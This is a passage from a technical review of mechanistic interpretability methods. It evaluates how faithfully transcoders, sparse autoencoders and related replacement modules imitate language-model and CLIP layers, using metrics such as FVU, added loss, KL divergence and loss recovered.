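*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) soon reported the opposite ranking. It released hundreds of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models and a set of transcoders for the version with about 2 billion parameters. On the six layers it compared, the transcoders added more loss than SAEs trained on the MLP output.

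A great deal differed between the two studies:

| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Training tokens | 60 million | 4 billion |
| Features per model dimension | 32 | about 7 |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | Sum of activations | Number of active features |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. It sets activations that don't exceed the threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. A penalty on the sum of activations also shrinks the features that should be active, which hurts reconstruction. Gemma 2's MLP layers are gated, meaning they multiply two sets of neuron values together. Those in GPT-2 and Pythia don't, and a product may be harder for a transcoder to imitate.

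Paulo and colleagues trained plain transcoders and SAEs on Pythia-160M, a smaller member of a model family that Dunefsky and colleagues had used, and the transcoders again added more loss than the SAEs. Pythia has no gated layers, so Gemma's architecture can't fully explain the gap. Like Lieberum and colleagues, they trained on billions of tokens and controlled sparsity without a penalty on the sum of activations. My best guess is that SAEs gained more from these improvements than transcoders did, but nobody has varied one factor at a time on the same model. The transcoders' clear advantage in *Sparse Transformer* doesn't contradict this, because the layer they imitated there was itself sparse.

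### Adding a linear path

Paulo and colleagues proposed a remedy, the skip transcoder, based on an argument about rank. As long as the same set A of features stays active, the Jacobian of a plain transcoder is

$$J_T = \sum_{i \in A} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where d_i and e_i are again the decoder and encoder vectors of feature i. Each term is a matrix of rank one. With 32 active features, the rank of the sum is at most 32, so small changes of the input can move the output in at most 32 independent directions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, and its original MLP layers respond in many more directions than that. The skip transcoder's extra matrix W_skip adds directly to the Jacobian and can have full rank.

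Paulo and colleagues measured the added loss as a percentage of the original loss:

| Model | Active features | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder had the lowest added loss in every row, though its lead over the SAE ranged from small on Pythia-410M to threefold on Gemma 2 2B. More active features should reduce the error, but the plain transcoder's added loss rose from 1.23% to 1.46% when the number of active features increased to 64. A poor training run may be the cause.

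The extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement. On Pythia-160M, W_skip has about 590,000 entries, while the transcoder's encoder and decoder together have about 50 million. The linear path seems to do something that sparse features do badly.

The skip connection also complicates the comparison. W_skip is a dense matrix that acts on every input, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. A skip transcoder can therefore have a lower added loss partly because a component that nobody has explained computes some of the layer's output. To find out how much, researchers would need to test the linear map alone and give the SAE a similar path from the MLP input. Paulo and colleagues report neither test, although they suggest comparing the skip connection with a separate linear approximation of the layer.

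The sparse features were still interpretable. In one automated test on Pythia-160M, a language model used a written description of a feature to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activated it. Its accuracy was 74.6% for SAE features, 85.4% for plain transcoder features and 86.4% for skip transcoder features.

Other groups soon adopted the design. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses skip transcoders, relying on experiments by Paulo and colleagues in which plain ones sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide new evidence in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained transcoders on Gemma 3 models with and without the linear path, and those with it had a lower FVU at a given L0. The same held for cross-layer transcoders. The release, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December, covers every layer of five models with 270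 million to 27 billion parameters.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs and transcoders on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence from the original model's predictions. This is a sensible way to obtain features that matter for the model's behaviour, but it means that behavioural fidelity is no longer an independent check, because the transcoder was trained for it. A low added loss is then weaker evidence that the transcoder resembles the layer.

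### How to read FVU and added loss

A replacement layer with an FVU of 0.2 explains 80% of the output's variance, but its error is still about 45% as large as the output's typical variation, because FVU is a squared quantity. Reducing the error to 10% of that variation would require an FVU of 0.01.

Replacing one layer often adds little loss despite such large errors, partly because one MLP layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, as Lieberum and colleagues point out. If the variation of the layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream, an error of 45% of that variation is only 4.5% of the stream. Lieberum and colleagues also found that SAEs on the residual stream itself consistently added more loss than SAEs on MLP outputs, even though the FVU was about the same in both places.

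FVU and added loss can also respond differently to a change in the model. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and applied them to the chat version. The added loss was almost as low as with SAEs trained on the chat version, but the FVU compared less favourably. They speculate that chat training creates new features with little influence on the next token, so an SAE that misses them would have a higher FVU but hardly any extra loss.

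The added loss also depends on the text. Among several collections, the Gemma 2 SAEs added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on multilingual records of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the result on the parliamentary records to the mostly English training data. The average loss added on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to the loss added on another.

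### The problem with "loss recovered"

Many studies convert added loss into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 100% if the replacement adds no loss, and 0% if it is no better than deleting the layer's output. Deletion is a very weak baseline, since almost any reasonable approximation does better, so scores above 90% are less impressive than they look.

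Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 and replacing one layer raises it to 3.10. If deleting the layer raises the loss to 5.00, the replacement has recovered 95% of the increase caused by deletion. This percentage depends on how the layer is deleted. Setting its output to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, while setting it to its average over the data disrupts them less. If using the average raises the loss only to 3.50, the same replacement has recovered 80%.

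The score also isn't comparable between replacements at different places in a network. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its average raises the loss far more than replacing a single layer's output with its average. A residual-stream SAE can therefore add much more loss than an MLP transcoder and still score higher. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the loss itself, with the original model and the model with the layer's output averaged as upper and lower limits on performance.

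### Translating loss into training compute

Another way to interpret added loss is to estimate how much less training would have caused the same loss. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted an SAE with 16 million features into one layer of GPT-4, and the resulting model predicted text no better than one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The experiment used an SAE on the residual stream, not a transcoder. Everything earlier layers pass on goes through that point, so replacing it probably did more damage than replacing one MLP layer would. The experiment also didn't test whether a sparse module can imitate a layer's computation. But it shows that a small-looking loss can be misleading when a model is large and each further improvement takes a lot of compute.

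The percentages in Paulo and colleagues' table look different when converted in this way. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a plausible value for language models. If the loss rises by a fraction r, the equivalent share of the compute is then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = (1+r)^{-1/0.05} = (1+r)^{-20}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE's 1.60% increase in loss corresponds to about 73% of the original compute, and the skip transcoder's 0.53% increase corresponds to about 90%. The hypothetical replacement that recovered 95% of the loss raised the loss by 3.3%, which corresponds to about 52%. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the exponent.

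Compute is a better measure than loss recovered because its baseline is a working model instead of a broken one, but it still reduces the damage to one number. A model with a replaced layer can have the same loss as a model with less training and make quite different mistakes. The compute figure doesn't show whether the replacement has made the model slightly less accurate everywhere or removed one skill completely.

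### From one layer to the whole model

Tracing a computation through a network usually requires transcoders in every layer, and single-layer experiments don't measure how their errors interact. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If a skip transcoder in each layer raised the loss by 0.53% and these increases simply added, the loss would rise by about 14%, which under the same assumption corresponds to training with roughly 8% of the compute. Researchers can measure the interaction between the errors only by replacing all the layers together.

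The added loss cannot identify the mechanism either, just as matching outputs could not distinguish the two sorting programs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, because the transcoder has a different functional form from the layer, it is hard to work out from the transcoder how to edit the layer's weights to change the model's behaviour precisely.

The pair from Pythia-410M illustrates that loss is a poor guide to mechanism. The SAE only rewrote the input to the original MLP layer, which then did all of its usual computation. The transcoder replaced that layer and did the computation itself. The two losses were still nearly equal, at 3.36 and 3.35.

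## Experiments that replace every layer at once

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLP layers of their 18-layer research model at once with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's. The model's first layer has no MLP. The attention layers remained and ran on the altered residual stream, so errors could spread to later token positions as well as to later layers. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts.

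### What agreement on half the prompts means

The prompts were short excerpts from a public collection of texts. One is a sentence about projectors that breaks off after "depending on how images are", and the correct next word is "projected". The researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly, so the original model scores 100% on this set, and the altered model is correct whenever its prediction matches the original's. The altered model scores about 50%.

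That comparison is a little unfair to the CLT. The original model was less than 80% confident about each of these tokens, so some of its correct predictions were partly luck. An equally good model, trained the same way from a different random start, would miss some of them too. Leaving out easy tokens lowers the agreement rate, but leaving out every token the original got wrong probably raises it, because many of those are close calls where a tiny deviation changes the top token. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

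Small errors in each layer could produce this result. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently preserves the top token with probability p, then p¹⁷ = 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.96, so each layer changes the prediction only about 4% of the time. At the same rate per layer, a model with 62 layers, such as Gemma 3 27B, would keep its top token on about 8% of the prompts. This is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and one layer usually matters less in a deeper model. Still, transcoders that rarely change the prediction when they replace a single layer may change it often when they replace every layer of a deep network.

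Agreement rose as the CLT grew from 300,000 to 10 million features. The larger CLTs also had lower reconstruction errors at roughly the same L0, so the improvement did not require more active features per token.

CLTs also matched the original more often than sets of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). This comparison measures size by number of features, which favours CLTs because each of their features has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In an 18-layer model, a CLT has roughly nine times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs were better on some metrics and about equal on others.

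A CLT may help with error propagation in particular. While the last PLT computes its output from a stream that 16 earlier replacements have altered, a CLT builds part of the same output from features in early layers, where the stream is still close to the original. However, the original layers may not compute their outputs this way, as in the example of the shortened chain of Copenhagen features.

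Ameisen and colleagues also tried a baseline that used no transcoder and instead set all neurons below a threshold to zero. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, who later revisited this result, neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and replacement.

### The same transcoders under three protocols

The 50% figure combines the damage from each local error with the damage from the interaction between errors. Bushnaq and colleagues separated the two by testing the same transcoders under the single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating protocols. They used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and transcoders with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per token position. The transcoders were trained to minimise the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions, instead of the usual squared error in the layer's output.

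Some of the PLTs were trained one at a time, with the other three MLP layers intact. Replacing a single layer with one of these PLTs raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, averaged over the layers. Replacing all four layers at once raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

If the four errors were independent, the joint loss should be close to four times the single loss, or 0.52 to 0.76. The actual joint loss is 8% to 30% higher if we compare the low ends of the ranges with each other and the high ends with each other. But each range covers several transcoders, and the one with the lowest single loss need not have the lowest joint loss. In the most extreme pairings, the joint loss would be 26% below or 90% above four times the single loss. In every case, it is far below the 2.1 to 3.0 expected from identical errors, which would make the joint loss about 16 times the single loss.

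This looks reassuring, but a small interaction between layers matters more in a deeper network. Suppose that the errors of L layers have equal length once they reach the end of the network, and that the average cosine of the angle between two of them is ρ. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the total error,

$$\frac{\text{joint loss}}{\text{sum of single losses}} \approx 1 + (L-1)\,\rho$$

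With four layers, an excess of 8% corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.03 and an excess of 30% to ρ ≈ 0.10. With the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the same values of ρ would make the joint increase in loss about 1.6 to 3.5 times the sum of the separate increases. The earlier estimate that skip transcoders in every layer of that model would raise its loss by 14% assumed that the increases add, and with this much interaction the figure would be between 23% and 49%. The squared rule holds only for small errors, and ρ could well be different in another model, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the interaction grows with depth.

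Replacing even a single layer adds a large loss for this model. The smallest increase, 0.13, is equivalent to undoing almost three quarters of the training. On Bushnaq and colleagues' training curve, an added loss of 0.23 is equivalent to training with about 12% of the original compute, and 0.31 to training with about 8%. In a model with only four layers, each MLP layer does a large share of the computation, and few later layers remain to correct an error.

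### Transcoders that correct one another's errors

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained sets of four PLTs jointly, some under the clean-input protocol and some under the error-propagating protocol. Joint training gave better results as long as the test used the same protocol as the training:

| How the PLTs were trained | Added loss under the training protocol | Added loss under another protocol |
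|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 (one layer) | 0.56–0.99 (all four together) |
| Jointly, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Jointly, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean inputs) |

The probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1.2 (as a geometric average over the text) when the added loss is 0.18, and by a factor of 18 to 33 when it is 2.9 to 3.5. Both tests use the same transcoders and differ only in whether each one receives the original stream or the stream altered by the others. CLTs failed in the same way.

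Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained jointly learn to compensate for one another's errors. The two-layer example shows how this could happen. The original layers compute MLP₁(x) = 2x and MLP₂(x) = x², and a stream that starts at 1 ends at 12. Suppose the first replacement overshoots by 1, so that T₁(x) = 2x + 1. If the training loss depends only on the final output, training need not correct the first replacement's error, because the second replacement can cancel it.

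With clean inputs, T₂(x) = x² − 1 cancels the mistake for every starting value. With propagated errors, the second replacement receives an input that is 1 too high. It can subtract 1, square the result, and then subtract 1 again, which gives T₂(x) = (x − 1)² − 1. The final values for a stream that starts at 1 are:

| Second replacement | Clean-input | Error-propagating | Only the first layer replaced | Only the second layer replaced |
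|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| (x − 1)² − 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

Each pair produces the correct value of 12 under its own protocol and fails all the other tests. The second pair would also mislead someone trying to understand the original network, who would find a step that subtracts 1 before squaring and might look for its purpose in the original, which has no such step. Real transcoders could also contain features that repair another transcoder's errors, and these might look as meaningful as any other feature.

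A simpler explanation for the failures under a different protocol is that the transcoders trained on clean inputs never received an altered stream and may handle unfamiliar inputs badly. But the PLTs trained one at a time had never received an altered stream either, and all four together added 0.56 to 0.99, far less than 2.9 to 3.5. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation unless the jointly trained PLTs altered the stream much more. That would also fit the account of Bushnaq and colleagues, because joint training allows large errors in the middle of the network if they cancel by the end.

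Measuring each transcoder's local error would help show whether compensation or unfamiliar inputs are the main cause. If compensation is, the jointly trained PLTs should have large errors that point in opposite directions, as T₁ and x² − 1 do. If unfamiliar inputs are, the PLTs' errors on the original activations should be small.

The failure on clean inputs is the more serious of the two, because the original layer receives these inputs and a replacement most needs to match it on them. A transcoder trained on propagated errors can contribute to a model that performs well and still be a poor copy of the layer it replaced. The good score of 0.32 measures the whole set of transcoders together, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

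### A comparison with the original weights

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same tests on their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD splits the original weight matrices into many simple pieces instead of training a new module, and on each input it keeps only the pieces that the output depends on. The altered model thus has the same architecture and nonlinear functions as the original.

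VPD added a loss of roughly 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. It never failed as badly as the jointly trained transcoders, but it didn't always add the least loss. Under the clean-input protocol, for example, PLTs with 16 active features added 0.23 and VPD added 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since VPD hasn't learned to correct a particular pattern of errors.

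VPD's developers designed and ran this comparison. One reason for caution is that VPD's training removes random combinations of pieces from random combinations of weight matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues point out exposes it to situations resembling both the clean-input and the error-propagating protocols. The transcoders were trained under only one protocol at a time. VPD's stability may therefore come partly from its more varied training rather than from its use of the original weights. Training PLTs with a random choice of replaced layers at each step would test this. A transcoder trained that way couldn't rely on a neighbouring transcoder's error, because that neighbour would often be absent.

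The other reason is that VPD's loss was about the same when it replaced one layer as when it replaced four, and its single-layer loss was about twice that of the PLTs trained one at a time. An exact copy has similar losses under all three protocols because all of them are close to zero, but an imperfect copy should do less damage when it replaces fewer layers. VPD's errors in different layers may partly cancel when all the layers are altered together. Similar losses under all three protocols are therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness when the losses are this large.

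VPD had a clearer advantage in an earlier comparison with PLTs and CLTs trained in the usual way, on the squared error of each layer's output. With all four MLP layers replaced, VPD added less loss at a given sparsity, whether the researchers counted active pieces per weight matrix, active pieces per MLP layer or active parameters. But only VPD had trained on the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues call the comparison "arguably somewhat unfair", and VPD's advantage at a given sparsity disappeared once all the methods trained on predictions.

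### Should transcoders learn from the model's predictions?

End-to-end training means training a replacement on the model's final predictions. The protocol experiment shows its main danger, but there are good reasons to want it.

A transcoder can use only a few features at a time, and training it on squared error may lead it to use them for variation that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a perfect reconstruction of the hidden activations would include "superposition noise", activity that arises because features overlap and does not affect the output. On this view, some of the reconstruction error is harmless, and reducing that error wastes capacity.

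End-to-end training under the error-propagating protocol also prepares the transcoders for the inputs they receive in use. In the four-layer model, the best jointly trained set increased the loss by 0.32, compared with 0.56 for the best set trained one layer at a time. Both sets were trained to minimize KL divergence, so joint training by itself reduced the added loss by about 43%.

The main objection is that some of this improvement may come from compensation. End-to-end training may also make the features more arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with another random seed, the best matches between features from the two runs averaged a cosine similarity of 0.44 for end-to-end PLTs and 0.81 for PLTs trained on squared error.

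A compromise is to train on both objectives. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their transcoders this way, and Shabalin and Piotrowski combined each layer's FVU with a KL term scaled to match the FVU loss, following Karvonen (2025). The local term discourages compensation because it penalizes a replacement for introducing an error, even one that cancels another replacement's error.

A small calculation shows how far this helps. Suppose that sparsity forces the first of two replacements to make an error ε, and the second can choose its own error c. Under the clean-input protocol, the total error is ε + c. If the training loss gives the squared total error a weight w relative to the local error, the second replacement minimises

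$$c^2 + w\,(\varepsilon + c)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = -\frac{w}{1+w}\,\varepsilon$$

With equal weights, the second replacement cancels half of the first one's error. It cancels about 9% when w = 0.1 and nearly all of the error when w is large. A local term therefore reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, and the amount that remains depends on a weight that researchers may have chosen for other reasons.

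Training on KL divergence one layer at a time avoids the problem more directly, because a transcoder trained alone cannot learn to correct other transcoders' errors. The PLTs that Bushnaq and colleagues trained this way were the most robust of their transcoders. These PLTs had a higher joint loss than the best jointly trained set, but that loss better indicates how well each transcoder can replace its layer.

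### Better predictions from a less accurate copy

The argument for end-to-end training is based on the assumption that reducing reconstruction error doesn't always improve predictions. The strongest evidence for this is Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that adding a linear correction to pruned neurons gave them a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a higher FVU.

On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons of each layer, without correction, gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the FVU was so high because Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation step after each MLP layer.

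They then added a learned correction to each layer's pruned output y:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

The matrix W_recon starts as the identity, so the correction initially changes nothing. Although the matrix is dense, it doesn't bring back the complexity that pruning removed. The pruned output is a sum of a few neurons' output vectors, and multiplying this sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each vector by it and then adding. The corrected replacement is therefore a sparse sum of the same neurons, with adjusted output vectors and a constant added. The original weights alone determine which neurons are active and how strongly.

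In Gemma 3 4B, W_recon has about 6.6 million entries per layer, while a transcoder with 262,000 features has more than a billion encoder and decoder weights. A modest adjustment to the original neurons preserved the model's predictions better than a far larger module trained from scratch.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried more elaborate corrections. One adds a linear path from the layer's input, as a skip transcoder does, and another adds a separate learned contribution for each active neuron. On Gemma 3 4B, these extra terms lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. Across the models they tested, the transcoders' FVU was between those of the basic correction and the version with the linear path.

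Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude from these results that transcoders capture some structure that is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. If so, choosing between transcoders by FVU may favour those that capture more of this structure.

This argument has two gaps. First, the corrections were trained partly on KL divergence, but most of the open-source transcoders in the comparison were not. A fairer test would give every transcoder the same linear correction and additional training. If the transcoders' KL divergence then fell below that of the neurons, the neurons' advantage would have come from the training objective. Second, corrections trained together could learn to offset one another, which could explain some of the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski judge the replacement model "taken as a whole", which suggests that they replaced every MLP layer, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B. The corrections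 have less freedom to offset one another than complete transcoders do, because they can't change which neurons are active, but only a test under several protocols would show how much they do it.

The result also makes it harder to choose a metric. KL divergence is closer than FVU to what most people mean by preserving a model's behaviour, but it is easier to improve without copying the layers. Although FVU counts irrelevant errors, it reveals compensation because it counts two errors separately even when they cancel at the output. Reporting both metrics would be more informative than reporting either alone, for transcoders trained on neither the test protocol nor the test measure.

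### Replacing layers in an image model

Results from image models look more encouraging at first. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* describes CLTs for two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's 12-layer image transformer cuts an image into square patches, assigns a vector to each patch, and adds another vector, the [CLS] token, that gathers information about the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by picking the label whose representation is closest to the image's final representation.

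The researchers trained CLTs on activations from three image datasets, then replaced consecutive MLP layers under the error-propagating protocol. They report that the CLTs preserved classification accuracy and sometimes improved it, especially when they replaced only later layers, or all layers but only for the [CLS] token.

Local fidelity doesn't explain why these replacements worked better than those in the 18-layer language model. The CLTs for CLIP had an average FVU of about 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the image collection, the version of CLIP and the method for enforcing sparsity. The largest CLT for the language model had a normalised error of about 0.115, which is within that range.

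The two favourable conditions limit how far errors can spread. An error in a late layer passes through few other layers before the output. How far an error spreads seems to matter more than its size. In one version of CLIP, the CLTs were nearly perfect in the earliest layers and the last one, and least accurate around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). If the size of the error at each layer mattered most, replacing the early layers should have been the safest choice.

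Replacing only the [CLS] token's MLP outputs is an even milder test. In the version of CLIP with larger patches, a standard image produces 49 patch vectors and one [CLS] vector. If the patches keep their original MLP layers, their 49 vectors stay largely intact, and attention continues to bring accurate information from them to the [CLS] token, however inaccurate its own vector has become. Ameisen and colleagues replaced their language model's MLP layers at every position, so attention also collected altered information.

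Classification accuracy can also stay high despite errors in the replacement layers, because the final representation only has to be closer to the right label than to the others. CIFAR-100, one of the image collections, has 100 labels, while the four-layer language model of Bushnaq and colleagues chooses among 50,277 tokens, many of which are plausible continuations at the same point. In another experiment on CLIP, the researchers kept only the four most important of the 12 source layers that contribute to the final representation, and accuracy recovered to the level of the original model. Since accuracy hardly changes when two thirds of the contributing layers are missing, it can't be used to detect small errors in them.

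If replacing the layers improves accuracy, the replacement is not fully faithful. Suppose the original model classifies 60% of the images correctly and the altered model 62%. The two must disagree on at least 2% of the images. They could disagree on many more, for example if the replacement corrects 10% of the images and causes errors on another 8%. The replacement might remove noise that hurts classification, which could be useful, but it would still be a less faithful copy. Agreement with the original's predictions, including its mistakes, is a more relevant measure of faithfulness than accuracy.

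An image collection such as CIFAR-100 is also much narrower than web text. A CLT for a language model has to represent patents, dialogue, program code and many other kinds of text with a limited number of features. The researchers trained and tested their CLTs on the same kind of images, so an encouraging result on one image collection may not hold for another.

### Why the outcomes differ

The number of replaced layers matters, but it can't explain all of the differences. Replacing four layers severely damaged a small language model, while CLIP, which has 12 layers, tolerated replacement under some conditions. The share of the computation that each layer performs and the number of token positions where the replacement applies are probably as important as the number of layers.

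Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders for Gemma 3 had a higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen models at a similar L0. They link this to the extra normalisation step that they also blame for the poor FVU of uncorrected neurons. A ranking of transcoders across model families may therefore partly reflect how each family normalises its layers.

Differences in training objective also make the results harder to compare. Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to match each layer's output, so the 50% agreement with the original model probably does not come from replacement layers learning to correct one another's errors. Transcoders trained end to end could have reached a higher figure while matching the individual layers less closely.

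A useful experiment would replace the layers of one model gradually, once from the last layer backwards and once from the first layer forwards, and record the KL divergence after each step. Replacing the last layers first would show how quickly local errors add up when they pass through few later layers. Replacing the first layers first would show how strongly the remaining original layers amplify or correct an early error. If the same transcoders did well in one order and badly in the other, how errors spread through the model would explain more of the damage than their size.

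## Experiments on what the unexplained error contains

A transcoder with an FVU of 0.2 fails to explain a fifth of the variance in a layer's output. The transcoder's features can still account for everything that matters to the network's output if that fifth has no effect on later layers, but every explanation built from them is incomplete if it contains part of the layer's computation.

Most of the evidence comes from SAEs, usually ones trained on the residual stream. An SAE's error is the part of an activation vector that its features don't describe. A transcoder's error can also come from a mistaken computation, so the SAE results only partly apply to transcoders.

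### Is the error worse than random noise?

If the error were mere noise, other noise of the same length should do about as much damage. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text. At one layer at a time, he replaced the residual stream vector x with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. He then repeated the measurement with a random point at the same distance from x:

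$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \lVert \text{SAE}(x) - x\rVert\,u$$

where u is a random direction of length 1. The SAE's reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random point did, depending on the layer.

SAEs tend to return vectors that are slightly too short, but this does not explain the extra damage, because shortening the original vector by the same amount had almost no effect. The damage also can't be explained by the SAE's errors at neighbouring tokens reinforcing one another in a way that independent random errors do not. When Gurnee altered only one token in each text, the SAE still did more than twice as much damage at that token as a random error did.

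The gap varied a lot between tokens. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and others did far more. Rare tokens had no larger gap than common ones, but a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers had a much smaller gap, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee expected this because altering one layer's output changes the model less than altering the whole residual stream. That explains a lower KL divergence but not a lower ratio, because both perturbations at a given place have the same length. Errors in layer outputs may point in less damaging directions.

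### Why random vectors are a weak control

Gurnee also pointed out a possible flaw in his control. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the rest don't affect the model's output, then half of a random vector's squared length lies in dimensions that don't matter, while the SAE's error lies entirely in those that do. KL divergence grows with the square of a small deviation, so the SAE's error would increase it twice as much even if nothing were wrong with that error.

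GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If all the relevant dimensions mattered equally, there would need to be about 350 of them to produce a ratio of 2.2 and about 170 to produce a ratio of 4.5. Dimensions in real networks don't split this neatly into relevant and irrelevant, but moderate differences in how much they matter could produce the whole effect.

A reader of the post suggested another explanation. A network that stores many features in superposition needs some way to suppress interference between them, such as a threshold below which it treats a feature as absent. A random vector changes every feature a little, and the thresholds remove most of these changes, but an error of the same length along a few feature directions would exceed the thresholds. A damaging error could therefore mean that the SAE had found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong. Gurnee replied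 that this theory predicts unusual damage from every reconstruction, whereas many did only average damage.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the random directions with more natural ones. One of their controls takes two real activation vectors from unrelated texts and uses the difference between them as the direction. If activations are sums of features with directions d_i and strengths f_i, this difference is

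$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i$$

so the perturbation consists of feature directions. Another control uses the difference between two artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Earlier work moved the original vector towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this exaggerates the damage because it partly erases the original content. Their controls avoid this problem.

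With these controls, the SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they caused about the same KL divergence as the artificial differences of equal length. The match was worse at some other layers. The comparison also uses averages, which could hide the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee saw.

This result doesn't make the error harmless. An error that does as much damage as a difference between two real activations is the kind of change the model responds to, and we would expect such an error if the SAE omitted some features. But the artificial vectors, which match only the mean and covariance of real activations, had nearly the same effect as the real ones. The test therefore can't distinguish missing features from any other error with a similar covariance.

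Covariance doesn't capture everything about real activations either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes attempts to build realistic activations by adding up SAE features. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect the output. The synthetic activations lacked these plateaus, even when they matched several statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of features. An SAE reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, so some of the damage it causes might come from leaving the plateau rather than from losing particular information.

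The training objective also changes the error. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the model's predictions. Lengthening these SAEs' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the KL divergence rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. These SAEs seem to place their errors where the model is less sensitive to them, but this works only up to a certain size.

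### Splitting the error into two parts

A more direct approach is to analyse the error vector itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear function of the original activation can predict. They fitted a matrix B and split the error e(x) = x − SAE(x) into

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\left(e(x) - Bx\right)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

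A missing feature leaves a linear error if its direction is perpendicular to the learned ones. For example, if activations have two numbers, a and b, and an SAE has a feature for a but none for b, its error is (0, b), which a matrix can compute exactly from (a, b). If the SAE also has a feature for b but sets every value below 1 to zero, the errors in b when b is 0, 0.5 and 2 are 0, 0.5 and 0. No linear function of b gives these values, so this mistake appears in the nonlinear error.

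Engels and colleagues used SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The cosine of the angle between its prediction and the original activation was only about 0.5. If the matrix had just been correcting for reconstructions that were too short, the two would have pointed in the same direction.

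In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as SAEs gained features, while the nonlinear error stayed about constant at a given L0. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear error decreased somewhat, though fewer SAEs were available there. The same pattern appeared at individual tokens, and reconstruction was mostly poor on the same tokens for larger and smaller SAEs.

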